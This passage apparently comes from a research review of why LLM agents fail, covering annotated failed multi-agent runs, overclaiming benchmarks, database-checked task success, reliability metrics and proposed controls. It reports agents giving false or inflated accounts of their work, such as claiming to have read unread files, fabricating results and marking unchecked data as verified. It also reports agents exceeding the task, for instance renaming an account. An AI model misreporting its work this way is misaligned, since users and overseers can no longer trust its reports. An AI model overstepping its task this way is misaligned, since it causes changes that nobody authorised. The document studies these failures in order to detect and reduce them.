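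- **Origin:** the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure.
- **Symptom:** the step at which the system gave its failing output, or at which the run ended.
- **Contrary evidence:** anything before the symptom that contradicted the mistaken belief, and whether an agent used it, acknowledged it without acting, or never mentioned it.
- **Detection:** whether an agent or tool flagged a problem.
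- **Response:** what the system did about the problem, such as retrying or making a new plan, and whether this removed the fault.

In the Alex Turner run, the failure began when the agent decided to rename an account, and it showed up as a long wait. Contrary evidence was available, but the agent neither noticed it nor responded to it.

### Early faults and unused evidence

In the Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, which is about the second step of a typical nine-step CaptainAgent run. The symptom usually appeared after a further 67% of the run.

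Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the origins of failure, and fabrications for 26%. Some agents passed placeholder text such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` to a tool, and the tool reported success. In CaptainAgent, the manager sometimes gave its team a garbled version of the task, so the experts never saw the real question.

| What happened before the failure | Runs (of 95) |
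|---|---|
| The transcript contained contrary evidence | 68 |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent acknowledged it but carried on | 19 |
| An agent received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent or tool flagged a problem | 29 |
| A response removed the whole fault | 0 |

Contrary evidence appeared in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those the agents did not act on it. In one case, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

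Problems were flagged in 31% of runs, often by Magentic-One's orchestrator, which keeps a record of progress and can detect when the agents are stuck in a loop. The orchestrator's new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. Four responses removed part of a fault.

Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo its effects on other systems, so the renamed account would have kept its new name.

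### Looking only at failures

The study includes only failed runs, so the 88% figure doesn't measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. If there had been another 133 runs in which agents acted on the evidence and succeeded, they would not be in the sample and the figure would still be 88%, but agents would have ignored the evidence in only about 30% of cases.

The finding that no response removed a fault is weaker still, because it is almost true by definition. The form records only faults whose consequences reached the final failure, so it excludes any fault that an agent fully repaired in time. Agents did repair some errors in these runs. In 11 runs, Claude placed the origin of the failure later than the step that human labellers had called decisive, usually because the agents had fixed the earlier error and failed for another reason.

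It is also unclear how well a model can do this sort of annotation. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1, the best unaided model they tested, attributed only 18% of failures correctly. Even their own method located the faulty step in 22% to 34% of Magentic-One runs, depending on the model.

The step Claude identified as the origin of the failure matched the human label exactly in 45% of the 88 labeled runs, and was within one step of it in 59%. Some disagreement is expected because the human labels mark the decisive step, which can come after the fault that led to it. But in a nine-step run, a random guess would be within one step of the label nearly a third of the time. No person checked Claude's judgments about contrary evidence, and contradictions are easier to find when one already knows that the run failed.

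Of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full collection, 26 ended because the orchestrator crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked one of its requests. These crashes had little to do with the agents' reasoning. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labellers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures.

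An agent whose run crashes has no further chance to use the evidence. About 16 of the 95 runs ended with one of these invented answers. Leaving them out could lower the 88% figure, but to no less than 85%, so the crashes don't explain the main result. The age of the agents is harder to allow for, because both collections date from 2025 and newer agents may make better use of the evidence.

### Verification failures in MAST

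Most earlier studies of failed runs labelled the symptoms. The best-known set of labels is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and faulty task verification. The verification group covers stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, and checking incorrectly.

Claude assigned MAST labels to the same failed runs, and about 40% of the labels were in the verification group. Incomplete verification and incorrect verification each applied to 44 runs. Verification labels were bound to be common, because 72 of the 95 runs ended with a wrong output, and almost any wrong answer that reaches the user has either escaped checking or passed a bad check. Their frequency is therefore weak evidence that better verifiers are the most urgent need.

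The labels also don't show what the verifier should have checked. The 44 cases of incorrect verification began with 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. Checking the source of each claim could catch a fabrication, but it wouldn't help a team that had received the wrong question.

### Reports of work that never happened

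An agent can also ignore evidence about its own actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and report what they had covered. The tasks included auditing a billing service and checking mathematical proofs. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results.

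Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, 67.9% of reviews missed at least one file. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers had also planted defects in the files:

| Review | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
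|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, but the agent claimed to have read everything | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, and the agent didn't mention the gap | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, and the agent admitted it | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Complete | – | 32.4% |

The agents that admitted they had not reviewed everything missed the most defects, so their honesty did not indicate a thorough review. But by admitting it, they let the user know that someone still had to check the rest.

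These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, after finding that simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce false claims. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

False reports are still common in practice. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also studied 339 claims from cases where an agent backed down after a user challenged it. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved.

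Such claims often accompany real work. One user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and said that this "ensures tables exist", but the code discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. The user found out when they restarted the server and got the same errors.

### Checking the database instead of the reply

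Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives a similar example from customer service. A guest asks for a quiet hotel room, away from the lifts and ice machines. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. Anyone who read only the conversation would think the task was done.

ThinkingBox runs an agent in a simulated business with working databases. Another model plays the customer and gives details such as the booking reference only when asked. At the end, code compares the database with the required result. The agent can reach that result through any steps, but fails if it changes the wrong record or makes an extra change. A model judge assesses only points that are hard to test in code, such as whether the agent warned that a quiet room wasn't guaranteed.

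In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and car insurance, and sorted each model's failed runs by their most prominent symptom. On average, 10.3% of failed runs ended in the wrong state after a successful tool call, for instance because the agent had updated the wrong record. The share was 27.8% for o3-pro and 2% for Claude Opus 5.

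In a much larger group, 79.9%, the agent never recovered from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. Some of these agents carried on as if the action had worked, even though the tool's reply showed that it hadn't. Each failed run got only one label, so some runs in this group may also have left wrong data behind.

An agent that notices evidence too late can do as badly as one that misses it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agents cancelled first, then found that no suitable seat was available. They reported this honestly, but the traveller no longer had a flight.

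*AgentAbstain* tests this with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and decline or query the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Li and colleagues ran every ThinkingBox task 20 times with each model. This lets them distinguish a model that can do a task from one that does it every time. If a model has probability *p* of completing a task, and the attempts are independent, then in *k* attempts

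- it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>
- it succeeds every time with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark for customer-service agents, proposed the second measure, pass^*k*. A model that completes a task 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in 20 attempts, but has only a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20.

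| Model | Average success in one run | Tasks completed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half of the tasks in all 20 runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, that share would have been only 0.03%. Its failures were instead concentrated on the other tasks, where it succeeded about 36% of the time.

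GPT-5.4 had almost the same average but a different pattern. It completed 128 tasks in every trial and failed another 45 in every trial. On the remaining 334, about two thirds of the benchmark, its results varied between trials, with an average success rate of 61%. A user could learn little from a single trial of one of those tasks about whether the next would succeed.

Retries can make unreliable models look much better. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of tasks at least once, close to GPT-5.4's 91%. But a user can benefit only if something reliably identifies the successful run. Each ThinkingBox attempt also starts with a fresh copy of the database, whereas a real business would still have the mistaken refunds and cancellations from the failed attempts.

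Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from success. For each task they calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on that task, then average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always completes the same half of the tasks therefore scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0, even though both succeed in half of all runs. The first agent is easier to use because people can learn which tasks to give it.

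The Princeton researchers also measured how well agents cope with changed conditions, how well their confidence predicts success, and how much harm their failures do. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary of the project, reports that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. It suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Another possible reason is that consistent failure also raises the consistency score, and such failure is probably more common among small models.

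Repeated runs could also help with the main weakness of the Villanova study. When an agent completes a task in some runs and fails in others, researchers can compare the two groups. If the agent receives similar contrary evidence in both groups but acts on it mainly in the successful runs, that would be a much stronger reason to think that ignoring the evidence causes failures.

### Controls and how well they have been tested

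*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a simple model with invented rates to show why detecting an error helps little unless the system then repairs it. At each step, a sound run has a 3% chance of picking up an error. A run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently and some chance of being repaired. After 100 steps, 11% of runs survive if agents never repair errors, 31% if the chance of repair is 5% per step, and 64% if it is 25%.

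For each of the 95 runs, Claude also judged which controls could have seen the fault and reached the affected part of the system. These were the five it chose most often:

| Control | What it does | Runs reached (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads evidence that the working agent didn't use | 70 |
| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and permitted actions at the start | 64 |
| Environment check | Compares a belief with the outside world before the agent acts on it | 41 |
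| Stall rule | Ends a run or calls for help when there is no progress | 38 |
| Source requirement | Rejects stored facts that have no recorded source | 36 |

In the Alex Turner run, a task contract could have blocked the change to the account, an environment check could have shown that the message went to someone else, and a stall rule could have ended the wait. But the researchers didn't rerun any failed task with such controls. They also had no successful runs, so they can't say how often a judge or a stall rule would interrupt an agent that was doing well.

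The independent judge has some direct support. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares each claim in a coding agent's report with the record of what the agent did. It looks for the kinds of false claim that they had found in their earlier cases. They compared it with a plain request to the same model, GPT-6 Astra, to find unfaithful claims:

| Checker | False claims found | Accusations that were right |
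|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 59.7% | 78.8% |
| Checker based on known kinds of false claim | 87.0% | 90.9% |

The same team defined the kinds of false claim and labelled the test reports, so part of the improvement may come from applying the team's standards more closely. The test also ended with the accusation, so it doesn't show whether agents would then repair their work.

Some reports can be checked without a model. In the file reviews, a harness could list the files that the agent never opened and attach the list to its report, which is roughly how Smyth and colleagues measured coverage. Requiring the main agent to delegate some of the reading to other agents was less effective. It made complete reviews more common, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

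Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built the environment check into an agent that plays simple computer games. The model has to record a prediction before it acts, and ordinary code accepts the belief behind it only if the prediction comes true. Arjmandi didn't test the agent without this check. The main experiment removed the agent's stored plan, and the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan rose from 0% to 100%. That comparison is weak, because the second figure measures departures from a plan the agent had never seen. The agent completed no levels in 52 runs, so strict control over its beliefs was not enough to make it good at the games.

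Better evidence supports a narrower control on retries. When a tool's reply gets lost, an agent may repeat an action that has already worked, such as a payment. Giving each action a unique key lets the receiving system recognise a repeat, even if the agent never notices its mistake. In a benchmark called LIMBO, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, these keys cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

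Human review depends on what the reviewer looks at. In another study the paper cites, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.
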